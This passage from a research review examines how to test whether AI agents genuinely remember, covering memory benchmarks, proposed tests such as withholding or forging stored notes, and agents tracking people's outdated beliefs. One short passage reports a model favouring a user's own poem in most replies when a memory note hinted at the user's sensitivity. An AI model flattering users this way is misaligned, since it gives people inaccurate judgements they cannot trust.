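The agent answers both questions correctly, but it may have sent out the salaries at step 2, because the rule wasn't in the context when it mattered. Perrier and Bennett measure this with two scores. Both look at short stretches of activity, such as these three steps:

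*weak persistence* = the share of stretches in which each fact is active at some step

*strong persistence* = the share of stretches in which all the facts are active at the same step

The stretch in the table counts towards weak persistence but not strong persistence. If each of the three facts appeared at some point in all ten stretches, but all three appeared together in only four, weak persistence would be 1.0 and strong persistence 0.4. Strong persistence can never exceed weak persistence, since facts that are active together are also active individually. Asking an agent about itself one question at a time tests something closer to weak persistence, but acting safely requires the facts to be present together.

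They add measures of how closely the active facts match a reference set, how much those facts change from step to step, how often repeated answers agree, and how well corrections restore an identity that has drifted. They also connect the two scores to a dispute over whether everything in a conscious moment has to be present at once or can be spread over a short time. They report no measurements on real agents.

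Many scaffolds would easily get a perfect strong score because they put the same instructions at the start of every input, but the model could still ignore those instructions. Perrier and Bennett accept this, since they treat having the facts together as necessary but not sufficient for acting on them. Having the facts together may not always be necessary, though. Their model of an agent's state includes its context, store, retrieved documents and policy settings, but not its weights. A developer could train a model never to reveal salaries, and it might protect them reliably even if the rule never appeared in its context.

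## Tests that separate remembering from reading a record

If a user asks her agent what she said in March about bullet points, a correct answer shows that a record survived and that the agent found it. Most published tests of agent memory use questions like this. They help people choose a product, but an agent can pass them without having learned anything, and often without having taken part in the conversations the questions are about.

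### What the long-conversation benchmarks contain

LoCoMo is a set of questions about long dialogues, each between two invented people. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), a dialogue averages about 600 turns and can run to 32 sessions. Some questions require one fact, and others require several facts, the order of events or general knowledge. The "adversarial" questions have no answer in the dialogue. Testers usually leave these out and score the other 1,540. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives a good reason for leaving them out: a system is marked correct for replying that it has no information, so losing most of the dialogue would raise its score.

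*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes LongMemEval-S as a set of about 500 questions, each with its own chat history of around 115,000 tokens. Some questions concern facts that changed during the chat history. A successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), has 451 questions about what a web agent should have learned from using a site, such as its workflows and traps.

The highest scores come from companies that sell memory systems. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* reports 92.5% on LoCoMo, 94.4% on LongMemEval and 64.1% on the newer BEAM-1M. The same company's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* acknowledges that independent results can differ widely. Supermemory (2026) advertises 97% on LongMemEval-S, but labels the figure "Recall@20", which normally measures how often the right passage is among a search's top 20 results, not how often the system answers correctly. *StaleBench* (2026)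 compares two systems whose top search result was identical for every question. When the model couldn't see the entries' dates, their final scores differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another.

LoCoMo's answer key also has errors. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) cites an audit that found wrong answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions. A system that was right every time would therefore score about 93.6% under strict marking, a point above Mem0's figure. But the marking isn't always strict, and one judging set-up accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on the right topic.

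### Why a high score may show only good search

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven dedicated memory systems with plain search of the raw history. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on LongMemEval-S with different inputs.

| What the model received with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% |
| The whole history | 84.0% |
| Notes from a dedicated memory system | 63.0% to 84.0% |
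| Passages from two rounds of plain search | 90.0% |
| Exactly the relevant passages | 92.8% |

With plain search, the model scored within three points of its score with perfect evidence, so the benchmark has almost no room to show that another method is better than search. The memory systems did worse partly because they dropped or blurred facts when they turned the history into notes. He and colleagues tested this model on only a fifth of the questions, so a gap of a few points means little, but none of the eleven systems beat the search. On some other memory benchmarks, matching rare keywords alone scored over 50%.

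Harder benchmarks leave more room to improve on plain search. On MINT-Eval, where many similar facts interfere with each other, plain search scored 34.5%. Two memory systems scored three to four points higher, but neither beat the 39.7% the model scored when given the whole history.

LoCoMo tests a system on dialogues between two other people, so a system that answers perfectly is like someone who has read their letters, which the causal theory doesn't count as remembering. LongMemEval uses chats between a user and an assistant, but the system being tested still receives them as a finished transcript.

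### Withhold the store

The most direct way to rule out reading is to take the record away:

1. Test the agent on a kind of task before it has any experience of it.
2. Let it do such tasks for a while, saving whatever notes it likes.
3. Remove the store and start a new conversation.
4. Test it again on new tasks of the same kind.

If an agent still shows an improvement after its memory store is removed, the improvement must come from the weights or some other learned part of the system. With a frozen model, only the store has changed, so removing it will remove the improvement. Goyal and Ray (2026) used this to check their own experiment in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, trusting a result only if removing the memory brought accuracy down to the floor.

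Comparing the agent with and without its store can mislead if step 1 is skipped. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with "skills", which are written instructions that an agent can load for a task. The study tried to identify the skills a model no longer needed. A model that scores 90% both with and without a skill can do without it. If the score is 10% both times, the difference is also zero, but the model can't do the task and the skill doesn't help. A published rule that drops a skill when the difference is under 10 points would have dropped 57.5% of the skills in the group where the model fails either way.

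A high score without the store is also ambiguous, because the task may be easy. Wang and colleagues trusted such a score only if some other model did better with the skill than without it, which shows that the skill contains something useful. Only 52.6% of the tasks with high unaided scores passed this check. Even a pass doesn't show learning from experience, because the model may already have had the ability, a possibility that only the test in step 1 can rule out.

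Systems that do change their weights have passed versions of this test. *SIRI* (2026) describes an agent that practises with a bank of skills, is trained to act the same way without them, and then works with no store. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a model that trained on its conversations had kept 80.4% of what it had learned after three cycles, compared with 36.8% for a model that repeatedly summarised its context. Summarising is a rather weak baseline, because a store that kept the original text would have lost nothing. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) turns LoCoMo itself into a withheld-store test by having a system write the dialogue into its weights and then answer without it.

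A model that fails the test may still retain something. O'Neill and colleagues' model, for instance, got every question about some facts wrong, even though those facts kept most of their effect on its probabilities. A model that passes once may also fail later. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind of training didn't establish whether old skills stay usable once the model has learned new ones.

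### Give the store to a different model

Suppose Marta's agent has become better at budgets, and a tester connects its stored notes to a model that has never seen those budgets. If the new model does just as well, the improvement was in the notes. If the improvement disappears, some of it may depend on the original model.

Goyal and Ray ran this test with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 48 invented histories. All the answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Which model had written the store made no difference when the facts were in a fixed format, such as project, deadline, date, but it mattered a lot when the store held free-form notes.

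| Model reading the notes | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen and Llama both did better with Qwen's notes than with Llama's. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5%. People often do best with their own notes, but Llama evidently had no special understanding of its notes that made up for what they left out.

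Larger models can also use each other's notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0% when it read a store it had built itself, and to 28.9% when it read one built by Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read rules written by the much weaker Mistral. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), however, coding agents benefited from other models' notes but most from their own.

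These results are about where the useful information is, and they count against crediting the *model* with what the agent learned while working. They don't show that the original agent wasn't remembering, because under the causal theory a memory can be something others can read.

### Plant a note the agent never wrote

For Martin and Deutscher, it matters whether a note comes from the agent's own experience. To check whether an agent can tell the difference, a tester could take 50 genuine notes on its past conversations, add 50 fakes in the same style to its store, and ask which of the conversations took place. An agent that only repeats what is in its store would accept all 100.

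An ordinary agent should do no better than chance at distinguishing its own notes from forged ones, because a model with frozen weights has no way to tell who wrote a note that looks like its own. It could reject a forgery that contradicts its other notes, but a careful tester would avoid such contradictions. To pass, the agent needs some trace of the real conversation besides the note.

The scaffold could supply this by recording where each entry came from. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compares a plain store, where entries don't list a source and a merged entry looks like a fresh note, with one where the software labels every entry. If the agent writes something down after reading an outside document, the label names that document. An agent with accurate labels could easily pass the planted-note test, but it would do so by reading another record, and someone who could forge the note might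 also be able to forge the label.

Nobody seems to have run the full test. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, with a task adapted from human psychology. A model goes through pairs of words in which either the prompt supplies the second word or the model has to think of it. Later the model is asked where the second word in each pair came from. The paper tests six open-weight models, with the questions coming either straight away or after a block of 20 or 40 pairs. Asking where a word came from is the right question, but a model can look up which words it wrote while the conversation is still in the context window. A version for agents would ask the questions in a new session.

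People sometimes fail such tests. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a person can remember a claim but be wrong about its source, and that other people's reports can become part of what someone later recalls. So an occasional mistake shouldn't disqualify an agent, but a score no better than guessing on notes about its own recent work would count against it.

### Replace a fact

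In June Marta changes her mind and asks for bullet points. If the agent only reads its record, correcting the record should correct its behaviour. If the old preference still affects what it does after that, a tester might suspect that the agent has formed something like a habit.

Agents can keep using outdated facts. *STALE* (2026), which covers 400 scenarios, reports that models can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the newer one. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for material on Indian classical music. The agent finds some but ties it to the user's former interest in the Pacific Islands.

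The usual cause is that the old text, or something based on it, is still in the store, rather than a habit. Marta's agent might have concluded from her dislike of bullet points that her reports should have no lists, and saved that as a separate note. Correcting the original note leaves the conclusion in place. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect on 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when a fact was corrected but an old conclusion remained, and 99.6% when the conclusion was also removed. It was 99.1% when an unrelated statement of the same length replaced the conclusion, so the drop came from the old conclusion's content and not from the extra text.

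Shu (2026), in *Authority Before Utility*, compared two ways for a scaffold to handle facts that a user had updated or deleted. One removes them before the model sees anything. The other only ranks them lower. With removal, none of the forgotten values appeared in the answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B. With lower ranking, about 29% of them did. (The scaffold was told in advance which facts were out of date, which is often the hard part. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that an outdated note reads exactly like a current one.)

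As usually run, this test measures the scaffold's filter more than the agent. It can show learning only if the tester deletes the old fact and everything derived from it, and the fact still affects behaviour. That would mean the weights or another learned part had changed. Shu's result is what we should expect from a frozen model.

### Ask in an unfamiliar situation

A question like "What did I say about bullet points?" reveals both that the agent should look something up and what to look for. Rathi and colleagues think this removes the hardest part of the task, realising that there is something to remember. Their benchmark, DolphinBench, instead gives agents jobs to do. In one case, a chief executive called Morgan mentions in January that they still get coffee at Blue Bottle when they're out early. Much later Morgan writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent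 has to order from the right café, although the request doesn't mention cafés or preferences.

The 600 tasks include only those that GPT-5.6 Luna completed twice when given the relevant messages and failed twice without them. The second condition excludes tasks that an agent could get right by common sense.

| Agent software and model | Success with built-in memory | Success with the best added memory system |
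|---|---|---|
| Hermes with GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7% | 70.7% |
| Hermes with MiniMax M3 | 26.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% | 35.8% |

Luna's lead is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only tasks that Luna could do when it had the facts. The other models may have failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to memory. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, whose product came first in two of the three comparisons. Even so, the scores are well below the 90s that the company reports for question-and-answer benchmarks. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise cites evidence that doing well on those benchmarks doesn't guarantee doing well when memory has to guide action.

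In *Locomo-Plus*, Li, Guo and colleagues go further by using later remarks that don't resemble the earlier ones at all, so a search for similar text is unlikely to help. For example, Marta might mention in spring that her doctor has told her to give up caffeine, and in autumn ask how to stay awake for a late deadline.

A tester also needs situations in which the memory should make no difference. Otherwise, an agent that always flattered Marta would seem to remember her feelings. Agents can also apply what they have stored too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose the better of two poems, one of them by the user. It chose the user's poem in none of 40 replies without a memory and in 26 of 40 with a note in its memory. One of the notes said only that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, and with that note the model chose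 the user's poem every time.

An agent that succeeds in a new situation can't have done so just by matching the question to a similar note. It may still be reading from a record, though, because a scaffold could copy every note into every conversation and leave the model to work out which ones apply.

### Decay and change through retrieval

Some researchers would look instead at how a memory changes. People forget what they don't use. Recalling one thing makes it easier to recall again and can make related things harder to recall. Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argues that an agent's memory should behave similarly. Logan requires that entries last across sessions, compete with each other so that unused ones fade, change when the agent retrieves them, lead to associated entries, keep their order in time, and gradually turn into general knowledge.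 Logan regards a system that fails any one of these conditions as a search tool.

Logan compared a system of this kind with ordinary search on four types of question, using GPT-4o as the judge. The system did better on 38 of 40 questions about facts that had been corrected. On questions about what else was happening around an event, it won 13 of the 14 comparisons that had a winner, but both systems failed on nearly half of the questions. None of the four types of question tested whether retrieval changes the memory. Logan proposes testing this by repeating a query and checking whether the ranking of the entries changes.

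A fuller version could copy the human experiments. The tester would give the agent ten notes about Deniz and ten about the office move, ask repeatedly about five of the Deniz notes, and then test all twenty. If the agent's memory worked like ours, the five practised notes would be easier to find than before, and the other five about Deniz would be harder to find than those about the move. This result would rule out a store that reading leaves unchanged, but little else, because even a word processor's list of recently opened files changes with use.

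Decay is just as easy to add. It takes one line of code, and nobody would say that line turns a record into a memory. The ordinary search in Logan's comparison already included decay, multiplying each entry's score by e^(−λt), where t is the entry's age. With λ at 0.02 a day, Marta's remark would lose half its score in five weeks (e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.5).

I don't think human-like forgetting should be a criterion. None of the theories of remembering requires it. The causal theory needs a trace that lasts until recall, and a person whose traces never faded would remember more than other people do. McCarroll objected that the simulation theory left hardly any room for forgetting, but this only means that forgetting has to be possible. It is possible for an agent whose store Marta can empty.

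Forgetting can still be useful, as the trouble with outdated facts shows. The benefit comes from no longer acting on the old fact, which an agent can do without losing it. If Marta asks when she changed her mind about bullet points, an agent that kept both notes with their dates can tell her, which it couldn't do if the older note had faded away.

### Whether an answer comes from the context or the weights

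All these tests treat the agent as a black box. With access to the model, researchers can change the context and the weights separately. Suppose an agent has saved a note about a conversation and has also been trained on the conversation itself. A tester could run the old weights and the new weights, each with and without the note. If the new weights do better than the old ones when both run without the note, the improvement came from training.

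*EVAF* (2026) applies this idea to a system that changes both its weights and a working-memory prefix, which is a set of learned numbers that goes in front of the text. To isolate the weights, it holds the prefix at its starting value and measures how surprising the model finds 30 new sentences on the same subjects:

effect of the weights = surprise(new weights, old prefix) − surprise(old weights, old prefix)

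A negative number means what the model learned carried over to the new sentences. For one small model, TinyLlama-Chat, surprise rose by about 8%, which the paper treats as nearly neutral, and the result varied from model to model. A tester who let the prefix vary could easily have mistaken its effects for learning.

Another method is to make the context contradict what the model learned in training. A tester can add a false statement to the context, such as "The capital of Hungary is now Debrecen", and see which city the model names. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed the context even when it contradicted their training. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an especially clear case, in which an agent's stored examples had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling the result. Given a sum that mentioned Tuesday, the agent identified 61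 as the answer, then doubled it anyway and gave 122.

Knowledge in a model's weights may sometimes override an updated record in its context, or at least make the model more likely to use an outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models received both an old value and its replacement. Whenever adding the old value turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the old value. Many of the old values matched common knowledge and the invented updates contradicted it, so training may have contributed to these errors. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of having the old value in the text. Repeating it with random codes for both values, as Goyal and Ray did, would remove the influence of prior knowledge.

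Researchers have also changed the model's internal parts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on older models in which adjusting certain attention heads made a model rely more on either the text in its context or the facts it had memorised. In other experiments, researchers blocked one part of the model at a time. They found that early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, mostly gathered stored information about the subject of a question, and later attention layers extracted the particular fact.

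Conflict tests show which source the model follows when the two disagree, but in ordinary use the sources usually agree, and removing either one may then leave the answer unchanged. Activation patching could help. A tester would copy the model's activations at the note from a run with "no bullet points" into a run with "always use bullet points". If the style of the reply switched, the reply depended on the note. Nobody appears to have tried this on notes in an agent's store.

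Even a clear result would only show where the information is stored. Whether the whole system remembers Marta's preference would still depend on where the note came from.

The table lists the tests alongside the claims they bear on, including the claims that records or learned abilities persist. None of the tests can show that the same individual persists, because an exact copy of an agent would get the same results.

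| Test | What it can exclude | Claim it bears on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long conversation | The information is lost | Records persist | Run |
| Withhold the store, with a test beforehand | The agent is reading its notes | Learned abilities persist | Run in part, on models that change their weights |
| Give the store to a different model | The benefit depends on the original model | Records, not the model, carry what the agent learned | Run |
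| Plant a note | The agent accepts whatever the store contains | The memory comes from the agent's own experience | Proposed, not run on stores |
| Replace a fact but leave related notes | Correcting one note is enough | Records stay consistent | Run |
| Replace a fact and delete everything derived from it | Old text is still guiding the agent | Learned abilities persist | Proposed, not run on agents that learn |
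| Ask in an unfamiliar situation | The agent matched the question to a similar note | The agent can use its records unprompted | Run |
| Insert contradictions and continue past the context window, as *Agentic Cognitive Depth* suggests | Consistency depends on having everything in view | Records stay consistent over a long task | Proposed there, not run |
| Practise some notes and test their neighbours | Reading leaves the store unchanged | The store changes with use | Proposed, not run |
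| Change the weights and hold the context fixed | The context explains the improvement | Learned abilities persist | Run on small models |
| Patch the model's state at a note | The answer came from the weights | The agent is using a record | Proposed, not run on stores |

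## An agent that keeps notes on what a person believes

An agent can keep notes on what people believe as well as what they prefer. It then needs both memory and theory of mind to answer a single question well.

Suppose an agent works for a team that includes Alice and Bob. On Monday Alice mentions that the contract is in folder A, and the agent saves the note "Alice thinks the contract is in folder A". On Tuesday Bob moves the contract to folder B. On Wednesday he sends Alice a message that may or may not mention the move. On Thursday a tester opens a new session and asks the agent what is in the note, where the contract is, where Alice will look for it, and what to tell her.

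### Four questions and three systems

The answers depend on how the agent works. A *note reader* answers only from its stored notes. A *fact reporter* answers every question from the current state of the shared drive. A *belief updater* also checks the drive, but changes its answer about what Alice thinks only when she could have learned something new.

| Question | Note reader | Fact reporter | Belief updater |
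|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the note? | Alice thinks folder A | Alice thinks folder A, or B if it has overwritten the note | Alice thought folder A on Monday |
| Where is the contract? | Folder A | Folder B | Folder B |
| Where will Alice look, if Bob only wrote about lunch? | Folder A | Folder B | Folder A |
| Where will Alice look, if Bob mentioned the move? | Folder A | Folder B | Folder B, if she has read the message |
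| Where will Alice look, if the agent can't see the message? | Folder A | Folder B | It depends on what Bob wrote |
| What should the agent tell her? | The contract is in folder A | The contract is in folder B | Bob moved it to folder B, unless she already knows |

As in the story tests, the version in which Alice learns of the move is a true-belief control. The note reader gets that version wrong, and the fact reporter gets the version about lunch wrong.

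The tester could also change where Bob put the contract. As long as Alice hasn't heard about the move, the agent should expect her to look in folder A whether the contract is now in B or C. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports a similar check, in which an agent read a transcript and had to identify its partner's top priority. The transcript stayed the same, and only the agent's own private priorities differed. The agent was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the partner's and 51.6% when they were reversed, so part of its apparent insight came from assuming the partner was like itself.

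If the agent can't see Bob's message, it has to estimate the chance that Alice knows about the move. If there is a 60% chance that Bob mentioned the move and an 80% chance that Alice has read the message, the chance that she knows is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the agent shouldn't commit to either folder.

Deciding what to tell her is easier. If a reminder takes ten seconds to read and searching the wrong folder wastes five minutes, the agent should remind her whenever the chance that she doesn't know is above 10/300, or about 3%. An agent that always sent the reminder would do nearly as well without considering what she thinks. Good advice is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, unless the tester includes cases where an unnecessary reminder does some harm.

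### When a note about a belief should change

Memory benchmarks often reward an agent for replacing old information. *DynamicMem* (2026), for example, gives credit for a user's current habits and preferences only if the system overwrites the values they replaced. If Bob moves a contract out of folder A without Alice knowing, the agent should overwrite the note "The contract is in folder A", but it should keep the similarly worded note "Alice thinks the contract is in folder A" because that is still true.

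Some recent systems have separate rules for beliefs. The prompts in *SpatialToM* (2026) tell the model to change its record of a person's belief only on evidence that the person perceived or learned of a change. *UserHarness* (2026) applies similar rules, so a message updates only its recipients' beliefs. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), agents keep running notes on what each other agent knows, doesn't know and wants.

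The rule about recipients is a little too simple for Wednesday, because Alice may receive Bob's message and not read it. An agent could record this possibility in the uncertainties field of one of the formats in *SpatialToM*.

### How well models track outdated beliefs

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Alice's case. Six models read full histories of a simulated household, in which two agents move objects, send messages and see only part of what happens. At 218 points in these histories, each model had to say where each agent thought the objects were. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

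| Model | The belief is up to date | The agent doesn't know | The belief is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 100 | 94.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.3 | 99.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.9 | 46.1 | 40.5 |

The last column corresponds to Alice's case when Bob has written only about lunch. Two smaller Qwen models got less than 10% of the cases in that column right. The middle column includes cases like Alice's after she has opened folder A and found it empty.

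Claude and GPT tended to make different mistakes. Claude was wrong about 35.7% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same, but only 7.6% of those that should have changed. The figures for GPT were 4.4% and 15.9%. Claude's errors therefore look more like a fact reporter's, and GPT's more like a note reader's. However, each model ran only once, and neither followed a single rule throughout.

Yin and colleagues also show how an average can hide this problem. In a second task, about scheduling meetings, some people hear privately that a calendar has changed and others don't. A program that assumed everyone knew the true calendar would get 98.5% of the entries right, but none of those where a person's belief is outdated.

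An agent may also need to know what someone used to believe, for example to explain why Alice opened folder A on Tuesday. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with generated conversations in which people change their minds. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models averaged 63.9% on what people believed after such a change but only 27.7% on what they had believed before it, when guessing would give 25%. Two of the smaller models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on the earlier beliefs. Scores so far below chance suggest that these two models often chose the new belief instead of the old one.

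The models in that study were small or old, and the whole conversation was in the context window. A dated note would have made the questions about earlier beliefs much easier.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DynToM, a benchmark of 78,100 questions about what characters believe, feel, intend and do across five linked scenes, and about how and why these things change. In one example, John feels inferior in one scene and respected in the next because Beverly has praised his expertise. GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at identifying a belief within one scene (80.9% against 83.8%), but much worse on changes in belief (44.5% against 77.6%). Over all questions, people scored 77.7%, GPT-4o scored 64.0%, and the ten models tested averaged 33.0%.

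A newer system has passed the human score. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports 96.48% on 1,420 of the questions for a system that explicitly models each character's mental states and how they depend on earlier ones. This may not mean that the system understands people better than people do. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the stories and the mental states behind the answer key, so some of the human answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements with GPT-4-Turbo.

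### Whether a recalled description is enough

An agent can correctly recall a description of someone's belief without having theory of mind. The note reader recalls Monday's note, but it would still predict that Alice will look in folder A even if she had moved the contract herself. Writing the note may not have required theory of mind either. If Alice said "I think it's in folder A", the agent only had to copy her words.

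A note that is always up to date is a harder case. Yin and colleagues tested something close to this by giving six models a correct list of each agent's beliefs and asking where a particular agent would go for an object. Five models were right all 218 times, and the other was right 216 times. Without the list, they were each right between 145 and 191 times. So a perfect note leaves a model with little to work out about where someone will look. But a program had kept the list correct, which is most of what the belief updater does.

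An agent with perfect notes may still use them badly. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was among those that got all 218 answers right, but it completed only 8 of 40 tasks when it had to direct the household itself, with correct beliefs supplied throughout.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* describes a similar failure on a simpler test. Llama 3.1 8B identified what people in short scenarios knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

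An agent without notes might have Monday's conversation, the log of Bob's move and Wednesday's message in its context, and work out from these where Alice will look. If it can do this reliably and in unfamiliar situations, its lack of notes is no reason to deny it a theory of mind, because none of the accounts of theory of mind requires a system to store its conclusions. A person who forgot everything overnight could still follow the story of Sally and her marble.

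Such an agent would have the ability but might know very little about Alice. If Monday's conversation is gone and nobody saved a note, it can't find out that she thought the contract was in folder A. It needs some record, but the record needn't describe her belief. "On Monday Alice said she had seen the contract in folder A" would also work, and it would let the agent check its reasoning later. In Yin and colleagues' household, Claude's accuracy on beliefs rose from 71.2% to 92.3% when the prompt listed which locations each agent had seen or heard about. *Mind Modeling* (2026) recommends a middle course, in which a system stores beliefs and goals as hypotheses, keeps more than one where the evidence allows, and revises them.

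A note from Monday has one advantage over working everything out on Thursday. The agent wrote it before learning about folder B, so knowing about the folder can't have influenced the note.

People also rely on remembered facts about their friends. Bob may remember that Alice never reads her messages before noon, and nobody would say he lacks a theory of mind because he didn't work it out from scratch. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks using notes disqualifies an agent.

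Unlike the note reader, Bob can reason from what he remembers. At eleven he concludes that Alice hasn't heard about the move, and if she answers him at ten past, he changes his mind. An agent that used its notes this way would deserve the same credit. People also sometimes repeat an old fact about a friend without thinking, and they aren't using their theory of mind when they do, although they have one.

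### Notes on users over many sessions

Most studies of agents that remember people over many sessions focus on those people's preferences. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticizes LoCoMo and LongMemEval for treating a user's beliefs and opinions as fixed. Newer benchmarks allow beliefs and opinions to change.

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, built a test called PersonaMem. It has 20 invented users and more than 180 chat histories of up to 60 sessions each. One user likes pizza, later learns of a gluten allergy, and then asks for food recommendations. The model has to pick the best of four replies, and some of the wrong ones fit the user's old preferences. Leading models of early 2025 scored about 50% overall, with 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes but only 30–50% on fitting a reply to the user's latest situation. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) extends the design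 to over 1,000 users who often only hint at their preferences, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) starts from more than a million real social media interactions by 200 people.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a second agent that keeps notes on the developer. The notes include past sessions, an analysis of each session and an overall profile. They tested the pair on 500 programming problems with vague instructions, using simulated users based on 15 profiles of real developers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 59.7% of the problems with the second agent and 18.1% without it. Searching the raw sessions helped less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

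Much of the gain seems to come from dividing the work. In a trial on 100 problems, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user's mental state solved only about 27%. Zhou and colleagues also had 17 developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, some with changes, but there was no comparison group.

Zhou and colleagues use "theory of mind" to mean modelling a user's goals, preferences and intentions. A developer who prefers small edits isn't mistaken about anything, so the agent never has to distinguish the developer's beliefs from the facts. Most questions in PersonaMem don't require that distinction either.

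Users can be mistaken about the task. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 390 cases in which a request rests on a false belief. In one, a programmer sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher when the prompt told it to first infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them. That instruction also hints that something may be wrong with the request, so it probably makes the task easier in more than one way.

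*STALE* includes requests that assume an outdated fact is still true. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. With direct changes like this, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the old fact as outdated 92% of the time when asked about it, but objected only 30% of the time when a request assumed it. An agent with the same weakness might correctly report, when asked, that Bob had moved the contract and still go along with Alice's request.

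The table shows which of the questions about Alice each study tests, allowing for its different subject matter.

| Study | Material | What is in the note? | Where is the contract? | Where will Alice look? | What to tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Household and calendar tasks | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Single conversations | In part, as earlier beliefs | No | In part, as current beliefs | No |
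| Xiao and colleagues | Five linked scenes | In part, as earlier beliefs | No | In part, as beliefs and actions | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 60 chat sessions | Yes, as facts the user shared | Yes, as current preferences | No | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Past coding sessions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ruan and colleagues | Mistaken requests | No | No | In part, as current beliefs | Yes |
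| *STALE* | Long chat histories | No | Yes, as facts about the user | No | Yes |

Some of the studies span many sessions and others test false beliefs, but none does both. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can save a note about what someone believes, learn in a later session that the facts have changed, and still correctly predict what that person will do.
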